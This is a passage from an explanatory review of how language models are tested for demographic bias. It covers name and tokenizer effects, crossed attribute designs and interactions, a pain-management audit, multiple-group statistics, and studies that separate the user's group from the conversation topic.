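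For BERT, the accuracy was close to 100% for nearly every pair of groups, including pairs that differed only in race or only in token count, so tokenization alone did not explain the demographic differences. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were weaker. An and Rudinger did not match the groups on frequency, and single-token names are generally more common, so some of the apparent effect of token count may come from frequency. Some groups were also small. An and Rudinger found only seven three-token names for Asian men with BERT's tokenizer, and only eight single-token names for Hispanic women with the tokenizer for RoBERTa and GPT-2.

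Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined nearly half a million first names from Florida voter records and 12 recent tokenizers. Among the more common names with clear demographic associations, 64.8% of White men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of Black women's names. Frequency and length explained part of the difference, but after adjustment for both, the odds that a Black name was a single token were still 0.42 times those for a White name.

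Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether this matters inside a model by matching 200 pairs of names on race, gender, frequency, length and several other properties. One name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three. They measured how much probability an intermediate layer of the model gave to adjectives that fit the task, such as "excellent" for a fellowship applicant or "worried" for a patient. They designed this measure on half the pairs and tested it on the other half. On average across three small models, the single-token names shifted about 2 to 3 percentage points of probability towards the fitting adjectives.

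That average combines very different results. Qwen had clear gaps on all four tasks, Llama had very small ones, and Ministral's gap reversed on lending. At the models' output, the average hiring and clinical gaps also changed direction. The experiment shows that names matched on demographics can still differ inside a model, but it gives little indication of which way token count will move a final answer. Names with equal frequency in Florida's voter records may also differ in how often they appear in training data, which Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe.

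In a simpler test, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) found no sign that token count mattered. For *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, they had five small open models choose which of two names better fitted a sentence. Popular names had an advantage in all five models, but the names chosen most often were no shorter in tokens than the average name. All the names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s or the 2010s, so the test covered few of the rare names that tokenizers split most heavily.

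Four of the five models also chose names from the 1980s more often than names from the 2010s. Bhetwal and colleagues describe this as a bias, but several of their test sentences are about adults, such as someone filling out taxes for 2025. A person with a name that became popular in the 2010s is probably still a child, so choosing the older name can be a sensible inference. The order of the names had a larger effect than any demographic signal. Depending on the model, the first name was about 2.5 to 22 times as likely to be chosen as the second, so such tests must randomise the order.

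A tester can match the name lists by token count in advance, but the lists may not match for another model. Nayeem and Rafiei found 23,095 names that were a single token in at least one tokenizer, but only 4,052 that were in all 12. Using only those 4,052 names would equalise the token count across models, but it would leave relatively few names for Black women, and those might not be typical.

### First names with surnames

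A full name lets a tester vary ethnicity through the surname while keeping the first name the same. *Name of Thrones* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini predict students' mathematics scores, wages and chance of becoming a chief executive from their names alone. For each of five groups (White, Hispanic, Chinese, Indian and Thai), the study combined 100 first names, half female and half male, with 50 surnames. It then combined the White first names with the other four groups' surnames, for a total of 45,000 full names.

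The table gives the predicted school mathematics scores. "Own" means a first name from the same group as the surname.

| Surname | Boys, own first name | Boys, Western first name | Girls, own first name | Girls, Western first name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Indian | 83.2 | 81.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Thai | 80.8 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Hispanic | 80.8 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
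| White | 81.2 | 81.2 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

A Western first name lowered the predicted score of boys with Chinese surnames by 2.1 points and raised that of girls with Thai surnames by 1.8. The columns for Western first names test ethnicity more cleanly, because every row uses the same first names and so suggests the same gender and age. Among boys, a Chinese surname added 2.8 points compared with a White one, and the other surnames changed the score by at most half a point.

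Girls with Chinese surnames scored 0.7 points above boys when both had Chinese first names, and 3.1 points above when both had Western ones. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that a Western first name helps girls escape stereotypes about Asian women. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o-mini is less able to tell gender from a Chinese name written in Latin letters. With Western first names, the gap was between 3.1 and 3.8 points for all five surnames, which fits this explanation.

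A weak gender signal cannot explain all of the change, however. The model predicted that girls with Indian first names would score 2.4 points below boys in a national mathematics competition, and that girls with Western first names and Indian surnames would score 0.3 points above. It evidently picked up some gender signal from the Indian names. Asking it to guess the gender of each name would help show how much of the change comes from the strength of the signal.

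These differences are small compared with the variation between parts of the study. White boys averaged 84.7 in the main five-group comparison but 81.2 in the comparison with mixed names. Each prompt included several students, so a student's score may have depended on the other names.

Combining first names with surnames also creates new signals. A Western first name with a Thai surname may suggest a child born in the United States, or parents of different backgrounds, as well as Thai ancestry. Some of the names came from the rosters of national academic and music competitions, and Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo acknowledge that competitors tend to come from wealthier families. They expect the resulting bias to be similar across groups, but note that inequality differs between regions. If the model's training data included competition results with some of those names, its predictions of mathematics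 scores could reflect that too.

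## Stating the attributes outright and crossing them

Any list of names carries unwanted signals, so a tester may instead state the attributes in the prompt. In the salary example, the note above the question would describe the user as a 35-year-old Black woman. The tester then runs the same question for every combination of the ages, genders and races under study, a design called full crossing. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) crossed two ages, two genders and two nationalities. They opened each of 30 career questions with a line such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", giving eight versions of each question.

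Fully crossing the stated attributes balances them automatically. The women in the prompts have the same mix of ages and races as the men, so neither age nor race can confound the gender gap. Every combination is also easy to write. Johfre found no first name that suggests both old age and Blackness, but a few words are enough to state both.

### Average effects and interactions

Suppose a tester crosses two genders with two races and asks three models to score job applicants out of 100. The scores below are invented. A minus sign means a lower score for women or for Black applicants.

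| Model | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Average effect of gender | Average effect of race | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 78 | 70 | −4 | −6 | −4 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 72 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

The average effect of gender is the mean score for women minus the mean score for men, with both races weighted equally. For Model A this is 74 − 78 = −4. The average effect of race is 73 − 79 = −6.

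The interaction is the amount by which the gender gap differs between the races:

interaction = (Black women − Black men) − (White women − White men)

For Model A this is (70 − 76) − (78 − 80) = −4. Subtracting the race gap among men from the race gap among women gives the same number. The formula for two attributes relied on this quantity being zero. When it isn't, there is no single effect of gender. In Model A, being a woman lowers the score by 2 points for White applicants, 6 for Black applicants and 4 on average.

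Model B gives lower scores only to Black women. White women and Black men score exactly the same as White men, but the averages by gender and by race make the model look biased against women in general and against Black applicants in general.

In Model C, the average gender and race gaps are both zero, yet Black women score 10 points below both White women and Black men. White men score as low as Black women because diagonally opposite cells in a two-by-two table are always equal when both average gaps are zero. With three races, one group can score lower than all the others. For example, women of one race might score 2 points below the overall mean and women of the other two races 1 point above it, while the men show the reverse. All the average gender and race gaps would still be zero.

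Full crossing therefore produces the data needed to find such a pattern, but a tester who calculates only the averages will miss it.

### The 70 decision scenarios of 2023

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early large test of this kind in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They used a language model to write prompts for 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, on matters such as finance and housing. Crossing nine ages, three genders and five races gave 135 combinations for each decision and 9,450 prompts in all. They also ran a version that signalled race and gender through names instead of labels. They tested Claude 2.0, which tended to favour women and non-White people, and the differences were larger with labels than with names.

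Tamkin and colleagues tested every combination but estimated only a separate effect for each attribute, not the interactions between attributes, so a model like Model C would have passed their test.

The analysis also assumed that "yes" was always the good outcome for the person concerned. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human raters had checked only 29 of the 70 scenarios, and it drops five of them as faulty. One is about whether a telemarketing company should block a caller, and another is about whether to suspend someone's account permanently. A group that received more "yes" answers to those questions would be worse off, but the analysis would count it as favoured. Two scenarios out of 70 probably changed the averages very little, but crossing the attributes does not prevent this kind of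 scoring error.

### The pain-management audit

Studies have repeatedly found that doctors in the United States give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities than to White patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Richard Young and Alice Matthews tested whether language models do the same. They crossed four races (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) with two sexes and placed each of the eight identities in the same medical cases.

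In one condition the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", and in the other it gave a name instead, such as Lakisha Washington. The models had to rate the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and choose a treatment. Six cases were new and drafted with a language model's help, and 50 came from Q-Pain, an existing set written by a clinician. In the Q-Pain cases, pronouns revealed the patient's sex even when the prompt used a name, so only race had to be inferred from the name.

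The panel had 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Young and Matthews ran some of them with reasoning both on and off, which gave 24 configurations and 58,080 responses in total. They compared each of the other seven identities with a White man in the same case. This comparison would expose Model C because its results for White women and Black men would both differ from those for White men.

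None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points. Six differences were significant under a weaker correction that covered only the seven comparisons within each configuration and outcome. All six came from stated labels and favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

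The average effects were tiny. With labels, 15 of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', by a median of 0.03 points. With names, 12 of 17 rated it higher, by a median of 0.02. The average effect of sex on rated pain had no consistent direction. The choice of model mattered far more. For a White man, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

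For pain ratings, this is good evidence that any bias in these tasks is small. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because nine of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid could still be larger than 10 percentage points. Nine of the 17 configurations also offered opioids to the White man at least 95% of the time, so no other group could have been offered them much more often.

A pilot showed that the wording of a case can hide a bias. When the prompt included the patient's own pain rating, two of the four models repeated that number every time, so their answers could not reveal a demographic difference even with the attributes carefully crossed. Young and Matthews removed the ratings before the main test.

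The name condition also showed that labels have the advantage of avoiding the quirks of individual names, although a label's wording may have quirks too. In the six new cases, Gemma 3 12B appeared to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Each identity had two names, and nearly all of the gap came from one White man's name, Greg Baker. The other identities averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the test, the result could have looked like a bias against White men.

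### The statistical cost of many cells

Each attribute added to a crossed design multiplies the number of cells. Adding three ages to the eight identities in the pain audit would make 24 cells. This has little effect on the precision of the average effects, because every response counts towards each of them. Interactions are harder to measure. In a two-by-two design with equal cells, an attribute's average effect is calculated by adding two of the cell means, subtracting the other two and halving the result. The interaction is calculated from different pairs of cell means and isn't halved. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is therefore twice as large, and measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many responses.

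More responses do not help if they all come from the same few cases. In their main analysis, Young and Matthews averaged the responses within each case and then tested whether the differences were consistently in one direction across cases. With six cases there are only 64 possible patterns of plus and minus signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. After correction for seven comparisons, at least one p-value would have to be below about 0.007 for any result to be significant, so no result from the six new cases could have passed. Those cases account for 672 of the 1,386 comparisons, so the overall null result rests on the other 714, which come from Q-Pain.

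Having many cells also makes chance differences look bigger, because testers tend to notice the highest and lowest groups. *AgentFairBench*, the test with six groups of names, includes a proof of how large this effect is for a model that treats all groups identically but whose scores vary randomly from one request to the next. Adding a group can widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores but never narrow it. If the variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.128σ for two groups and 2.534σ for six, about 2.25 times as large.

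| Number of groups | Expected gap between highest and lowest, relative to two groups |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

In the salary example, suppose two runs of an identical prompt differ by $1,000 on average. Six groups that the model treats identically would then show an average gap of about $2,250 between the best- and worst-paid. A tester who compared that gap with the $1,000 would infer a large bias where none exists. An earlier draft of *AgentFairBench* made this mistake, taking a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial disparity.

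Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves a borderline applicant 10% of the time at random, two groups get different answers in 18% of cases. With six groups, at least two get different answers in 47% of cases.

Testers can correct for this by comparing the gap among six groups with the gap that chance alone would produce among six. They can multiply the two-run difference by 2.25 to estimate the chance gap, but this assumes normally distributed noise. *AgentFairBench* instead derives the chance gap from the model's own variation across repeated, identical requests.

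They also used a test that needs no estimate of the noise. For each profile, a program shuffles the six group labels among the six scores. It then averages the scores by group across all profiles and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one. The program has to use the group averages because shuffling labels within a profile never changes that profile's highest and lowest scores, so a test based on the spread within profiles would give the same value on every shuffle and could never detect a bias.

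### What a label leaves open

Crossing balances only the attributes the tester states. If a prompt describes the user as a 35-year-old Black woman but leaves out her income and where she grew up, the model may fill in those details differently than it would for a White woman. Crossing race with gender does not fix this, because the assumed income still differs by race within each gender. The tester could also state income, which would require more cells, but other assumptions would remain, as they did when Dafoe and colleagues added details to their imaginary country.

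Crossing attributes can also produce unlikely combinations. One of the six new cases in the pain audit was a patient with sickle cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black people, and the design required a White version of that patient too. Leaving the case out of the first part of the audit did not change the conclusions, but in other settings a model might react to how unusual a combination is rather than to either attribute.

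A label may also make the model respond more cautiously. Developers train models to take care with characteristics such as race, and a prompt that states someone's race for no apparent reason looks like a test. Young and Matthews suggest that this could explain why the differences that remained significant after correction, all in favour of Black patients, appeared only with labels. They did not test the idea, and their data give it limited support. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning off rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's with labels and 0.14 points higher with names, but the difference with names was too uncertain to remain significant after correction.

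Labels may produce a larger gap simply because they signal the attribute more clearly than names do. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, found that removing an explicit gender field from candidates' details reduced the gender gap in models' selections but did not eliminate it. The names probably still signalled gender. Less guardedness and a weaker signal would both shrink the gap, so the comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

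Few people introduce themselves as "a younger male immigrant professional" before asking for career advice. A model's response to such a sentence is a poor guide to how it responds in ordinary chats, where users mostly reveal who they are indirectly. Testing with these sentences is useful for systems that receive demographic details in a form, such as software that processes applications.

### Matched dialogues with neutral fillers

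A tester can also cross attributes without naming them, by hinting at them in conversation. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write short dialogues between a user and an assistant. The user never states a race, gender or age but mentions foods, hobbies or cultural references associated with a group. Every dialogue ends with the same request for five film recommendations.

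To study two attributes together, the researchers wrote dialogues with four user turns, two hinting at one attribute and two at the other. They then replaced one attribute's hints with neutral fillers (remarks that suggest no particular group). For race and gender, this gives four matched versions.

| Version | Two of the user's turns | The other two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | Hints of race | Hints of gender |
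| Race only | Hints of race | Neutral fillers |
| Gender only | Neutral fillers | Hints of gender |
| Neutral | Neutral fillers | Neutral fillers |

The difference between the race-only and neutral versions gives the effect of the racial hints alone, and the difference between the gender-only and neutral versions does the same for gender. The assistant's topics and the number of turns are the same in every version. Each attribute has two hints whether it appears alone or with the other, so a difference between those versions cannot come from more hints about either attribute.

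Yan and colleagues tested five models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the shift in the plot descriptions of the recommended films relative to the neutral version. With both attributes present, the shift was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the shifts for each attribute alone. Part of that difference may come from the measure, since there is a limit to how much a list of five films can change.

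They also calculated interactions using the difference-of-differences formula above. In Llama-3-8B, hints that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of films with racial associations by 26 percentage points when the user seemed to be a woman, but by only 10 points when the user seemed to be a man. Only 12 of the 405 interactions tested remained significant after correction, and the pattern was no longer significant when they pooled the five models.

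Generating the dialogues lets the tester fill every cell and keep the versions closely matched, but the conversations are unlike real ones. In the main test of single attributes, every user turn contained a hint, and Yan and colleagues describe the collection as stereotype-laden by construction. A real user might give one hint in a long conversation, or none, or several that point in different directions. Yan and colleagues also had to discard 22 of 300 mixed dialogues for race and gender on Llama because they were structurally invalid.

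GPT-4o also labelled which films were associated with which group, so its stereotypes could affect both the outputs being tested and the labels used to assess them. As a check, one of the researchers labelled 90 of the films without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The researcher's labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

The neutral version raises the same problem as an incomplete label, because a model may still assume something about a user who gives no hints. Hints that the user was Black shifted the recommendations in all five models, but hints that the user was White produced no significant shift in any. The models may already treat a user who gives no hints much as they treat a White one, or the White hints may have been too weak to convey race.

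Hints about a demographic attribute also introduce a topic. If a user mentions celebrating Kwanzaa and the model then recommends films about Black culture, it may have inferred the user's race or simply stayed on topic. Replacing the mention with neutral filler removes both the topic and the hint about race, so comparing the two versions cannot show whether the topic or the implied race changed the recommendations.

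## Conversation histories: the user's group or the topic discussed

The dialogues that Yan and colleagues generated matched each other closely but did not resemble real chats. A test that compares real conversations avoids that problem, but it changes much more than the user's group because people from different groups discuss different topics and write in different styles. Researchers have tried two opposite designs. A team at OpenAI kept the user's message the same and changed only the stored name, while a team at Oxford placed different people's conversations before the same question.

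### One message under different names

ChatGPT's memory feature can store a user's name and supply it to the model in later chats. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used this feature to run a name test on real users' messages. They generated two replies to the opening message of a chat, each with a different name in memory. They replayed only the opening message because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else next.

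The gender test used the 15 female and 15 male names with the most recorded births in the United States between 1960 and 2023, including Jennifer and Michael. Each name had more than 500,000 births, over 98% of them of one gender. Choosing names this way does not ensure that the two lists suggest the same age or ethnicity.

To study race, they took 320 names from an earlier study of employment recommendations, 40 for each combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two genders. They compared Black women's names only with White women's, and men's names only with men's, which holds gender fixed. The lists probably still differ in social class. The Black women's names include Lakisha, Latonya and Ebony, all from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment.

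The messages, 1.1 million of them in English, came from ChatGPT's paying users and covered 66 tasks such as debugging code and writing a cover letter. GPT-4o compared the replies in pairs. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, without knowing which name had produced which reply. Replies vary at random, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which pairs showed the same stereotype in reverse.

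One message asked for "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the name in memory was Anthony, but only about half the time when it was Ashley. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". A single message can therefore be very misleading, so there is good reason to test as many as a million.

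In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for each of the six OpenAI models tested. Story writing had the highest rate, above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but no other model exceeded 1% on any task. GPT-4o's ratings of GPT-4o mini's replies showed no significant difference in quality by gender or race.

Harmful racial stereotypes were mostly rarer than gender ones, except in travel, where ChatGPT tended to match restaurants to the ethnicity of the user's name. When asked for a restaurant in San Francisco, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended Asian fusion to a user named Quynh and a restaurant known for American cuisine to one named Carole. The racial results are less reliable than the gender results because GPT-4o agreed less with human raters about race. The correlation between its ratings and theirs was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for Black and White names and 0.34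 for Hispanic and White names.

The same messages appear under every group's names, so differences in topic or writing style cannot confound the comparison. The researchers also removed the few messages that revealed the user's gender or race. But Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot detect differences that arise from what people write. If ChatGPT gave worse answers to the kinds of message that women send more often, swapping names would not reveal it. ChatGPT also had the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time, so in most chats any information it had about the user had to come from elsewhere, including the conversation.

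### Different people's conversations before one question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tried to measure what the name swap leaves out. They added a new question to the end of a finished conversation between a person and a chatbot, and recorded a language model's answer. They then repeated this with the same question and other people's conversations.

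The conversations came from PRISM, a public dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). It holds 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models, along with each person's self-reported gender, age, ethnicity, religion, education and countries of birth and residence. People could discuss anything in 3,113 of the conversations, were asked to talk about their values in 2,460, and were asked to talk about something controversial in 2,438.

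After the opening message, participants saw replies from up to four models and continued with the one they preferred. Much of the text in a PRISM conversation was therefore written by a chatbot the participant helped to choose.

Kearney and colleagues wrote 534 questions in five areas. The answers should not depend on who is asking, as with Tonneau and colleagues' salary prompts, and a doctor checked that this was true of the medical questions. The salary questions include the one from the software engineer in Seattle.

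| Area | Questions | Example, paraphrased | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 102 | Should I see a doctor about a two-day headache? | Advice to seek care |
| Legal | 100 | Can my landlord raise the rent without notice? | An answer in the user's favour |
| Benefits | 100 | Am I eligible for this government benefit? | An answer that the user is eligible |
| Politics | 132 | Do assault weapon bans reduce mass shootings? | A liberal or conservative answer |
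| Salary | 100 | What starting salary should I ask for? | The dollar figure |

Pairing every conversation with every question gives about 4.3 million prompts for each of the two models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. All questions except those about salary had yes-or-no answers, and for these Kearney and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer. Measuring probabilities detects shifts too small to change the answer a user would usually see.

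They also chose the medical and legal questions separately for each model, keeping whichever of several versions of a question the model was least certain about. This makes the test more sensitive, but probably also makes the shifts larger than they would be for typical questions.

### The regressions and their controls

Unlike in a paired test, the whole conversation differs between users, including its topic, length, tone and vocabulary. The users also differ in several attributes at once. For example, the women in PRISM may differ in age from the men. Kearney and colleagues statistically adjusted for the other attributes.

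For one salary question, their regression for gender has this form:

salary = baseline + gender + age + ethnicity + conversation type + person + chatbot + remainder

The regression estimates one number, called a fixed effect, for each category of gender, age, ethnicity and conversation type. The fixed effect for women is how much more or less the model recommends to them than to men of the same age and ethnicity in the same type of conversation.

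The terms for the person and the chatbot in the original conversation are random effects. They account for the way conversations with the same person or chatbot tend to resemble each other. Each person in PRISM contributed nearly six conversations on average, and treating these as coming from different people would make the results look more certain than they are. A regression with both fixed and random effects is called a mixed model.

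The researchers count a question as sensitive to gender if the number for women differs from zero at the 5% significance level, and they report the percentage of questions that are sensitive. This percentage does not show whether the shifts are in the same direction, since a model might recommend higher salaries to women on one question and lower salaries on another.

Another regression therefore pools all the questions in an area and estimates the average shift. It adds a random effect for the question and drops the one for the person, which varied so little that the calculation often failed. It has no term for the individual conversation, so its margins of error are probably too narrow, because a conversation that raises one salary figure probably raises others too.

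The controls depend on the attribute under study. In the table, "yes" marks what the regression holds constant.

| Attribute under study | Age | Gender | Ethnicity | Conversation type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Gender | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Ethnicity | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Education | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Region of birth | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Region of residence | yes | yes | no | yes |
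| Religion | no | no | no | yes |

Kearney and colleagues did not control for a variable if it had an established real-world link to the attribute they were studying. For example, they left ethnicity out of the region-of-birth analysis because most Black participants in PRISM are from Africa. The religion regression controls for neither age nor ethnicity, so either could explain a difference between Muslim and non-religious users.

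The controls do not include topic. Conversation type is a poor substitute because it has only three categories, and of two unguided conversations, one might be about a job search and the other about a sick cat.

### Many detectable shifts, all of them small

In some areas, the models' answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, differed significantly on over 50% of the questions. The percentages were similar for age, religion and region. Answers to non-binary users differed significantly from answers to men on about 10% to 20% of questions. This is weaker evidence, because a 5% significance threshold would flag about 5% of questions by chance.

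Both models recommended lower salaries to most non-White groups than to White users. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The largest of these gaps was just over $400, or about 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. A sample of 8,011 conversations is large enough to detect even a tiny average shift, so many questions could be classed as sensitive because of gaps this small.

The other areas had no single pattern of advantage. Both models were more likely to advise most non-White groups to seek medical care and less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits. They gave more conservative answers to Black users than to White users, and more liberal answers to women than to men. The two models' answers tended to shift in the same direction on medical and political questions but in opposite directions on legal ones.

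Kearney and colleagues interpret these differences as reactions to the user's identity, which they suppose the models infer from the way people write. Their experiment shows only that the answers differ between the groups' conversations. A model that responded to the topic of conversation and had no information about the users' identities could produce the same results. Kearney and colleagues did not analyse which features of the conversations mattered, and they note that some users may have stated their identity outright.

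### Differences between groups and between conversations

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tried to find out which features were responsible. They put 50 questions from each of Kearney and colleagues' five areas to three newer or smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They recorded each model's actual answer instead of its probability, then averaged the 50 answers for each conversation and area.

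They used PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset, with 26,521 English conversations by people in India and the United States. In 19,981 of those, the participant received one of 560 ready-made opening messages, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry. In the other conversations, participants wrote their own.

The groups differed significantly in 136 of 240 combinations of model, dataset, area and attribute. Each comparison was for one attribute and did not adjust for the others, so a gap between ethnic groups may include an effect of age.

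For salary, the significant gaps between the two most distinct groups averaged $342.20, and the largest was $882.70. In the other areas, the average gap ranged from 0.66 to 2.22 percentage points, and the largest gap was 4.86 points. So even the groups furthest apart received different answers to only about two questions in 50. Adding any conversation changed the answers more than the difference between groups did.

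Individual conversations differed far more, by up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points on other measures. Comparing $20,000 with $342.20 is somewhat unfair, because the larger figure is the difference between two extreme conversations out of thousands, while the smaller is a difference between two averages. The typical difference between two conversations is a better comparison. For Gemma on PRISM, it was about $1,500 to $1,700, still several times the average gap between the most distinct groups.

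### Whether a model can tell who is writing

The models could react to a user's identity only if the conversation revealed something about it. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether PRISM conversations do so by asking Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to choose the user's group for seven attributes based on each conversation. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, most of which were about controversial topics.

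The scores below are micro-averaged F1 scores, which here equal the percentage of correct guesses. The table compares Kimi with a baseline that always guesses the largest group.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Kimi K2.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 58.9 | 70.4 | +11.5 |
| Gender | 49.8 | 58.6 | +8.8 |
| Marital status | 59.3 | 58.3 | −1.0 |
| Religion | 59.9 | 58.8 | −1.1 |
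| Age | 52.8 | 50.5 | −2.3 |
| Ethnicity | 73.2 | 68.4 | −4.8 |
| Education | 59.7 | 33.0 | −26.7 |

Gender and English proficiency were the only traits that Kimi guessed more accurately than it would have by always choosing the largest group. It usually guessed that the user was White, male, aged 18 to 34 and a native English speaker, and it never guessed that anyone was 55 or older.

A model's stated guess may not match the information it uses, so Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained linear probes on Gemma and Llama. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the user's group from a model's internal activity. In some later layers, the probes did better than chance for nearly every attribute. For pairs of equally large groups, their best scores were about 70, compared with 50 for chance.

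The models' internal activity contains some information related to the user's group, but the models may not represent the group itself. If younger people talk more about finding a job, a probe can predict age from activity that represents only the topic.

Poor guessing also does not rule out demographic inference as the source of the gaps, because the gaps are so small. Suppose a model takes 12% of Black users and 5% of White users to be Black, and recommends $5,000 less to each of them. It would be wrong about most Black users, yet the racial gap would be 0.07 × $5,000 = $350, about the size of the average gap that Neplenbroek and colleagues measured. The evidence from Kimi makes large effects of inferred identity unlikely in conversations of this kind, but it is weaker evidence against small effects.

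### Topic as the strongest predictor

Neplenbroek and colleagues then ran regressions to see which features of a conversation best predicted the advice that followed it. The features included the user's demographic attributes, the topic, 27 emotions, politeness, readability, length and the frequency of certain kinds of word. They used ElasticNet, a form of linear regression that shrinks its estimates towards zero, which helps when many features overlap. They ran 30 regressions, one for each combination of two datasets, five areas and three models.

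Topic was generally the strongest predictor, and in the Community Alignment data it always was. For Llama's salary recommendations in that data, the full set of features accounted for 77.5% of the variation between conversations. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while those about tight budgets or job searches lowered it.

Topic was less dominant on PRISM, which sorts conversations into only 22 topics and leaves 30% of them unsorted. For Qwen's salary recommendations, the largest topic effect was smaller than the largest effects of word choice and of how concrete the language was.

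Some of the topic effects look like reasonable, if crude, inferences. After a conversation about luxury purchases, models were less likely to say that the user should receive benefits. Other effects are hard to justify. After a conversation about pets, models were more likely to tell a user with the same symptoms to see a doctor. After one about abortion, Gemma's legal answers favoured the user more, while Qwen's favoured the user less.

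To compare topic with group directly, Neplenbroek and colleagues calculated the average difference in advice between pairs of PRISM users, depending on whether they shared a group and whether they shared a topic. They then averaged the results over all attributes. These are the figures for Gemma's salary recommendations.

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
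| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

The typical difference between two users in the same group is $194 larger when they discuss different topics. For users in different groups, it is $173 larger. Belonging to different groups adds only $25 when users discuss the same topic and $4 when they discuss different ones. In every area, the other two models also gave more similar advice to people who discussed the same topic.

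The table also shows that group and topic leave much of the variation in salary figures unexplained. Two users who share both a group and a topic still receive figures that differ by $1,483 on average, only 12% less than the average difference between users who share a group but not a topic. Narrower topics would probably explain more, since a category such as travel covers both backpacking and luxury hotels. The rest must come from other features of the conversations, including the chatbot's replies.

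### How a topic stands in for a group

A topic can create a gap between groups if it changes the advice and one group discusses it more. In PRISM, younger users were more likely to discuss job searches, a topic that led to lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest this partly explains why younger users received slightly lower recommendations on average.

The formula for two attributes also applies here, with topic as the second attribute. In an invented example, a conversation about a job search lowers the recommended salary by $2,000, and 10% of younger users have such a conversation, compared with 4% of older users. Although the model has no information about anyone's age, it recommends younger users $120 less on average than older users ($2,000 × (0.10 − 0.04) = $120). A tester who compared only users who had discussed a job search, or only users who had not, would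 find no gap.

The same topic can correlate with several user attributes. In PRISM, non-White and unmarried users also discussed job searches more often, so the topic would lower the averages for those groups too. Users living in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and Neplenbroek and colleagues link this to the models' greater tendency to send those users to a doctor.

Kearney and colleagues, however, used the same PRISM conversations and found the opposite age effect, with lower salary recommendations for older users. They tested different models and adjusted for gender, ethnicity and conversation type. Perhaps their models reacted less to job searches, or another feature of older people's conversations outweighed that effect. Neither study reports the age gap within each topic for both sets of models, which would settle the question.

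Neplenbroek and colleagues also estimated how much of the apparent influence of demographics is due to topic. They ran the 30 regressions without topic, then added it and measured how much the estimates for the demographic features changed. The median change per regression was, on average, a fall of 15.10%, and ranged from a fall of 41.70% to a rise of 11.76%.

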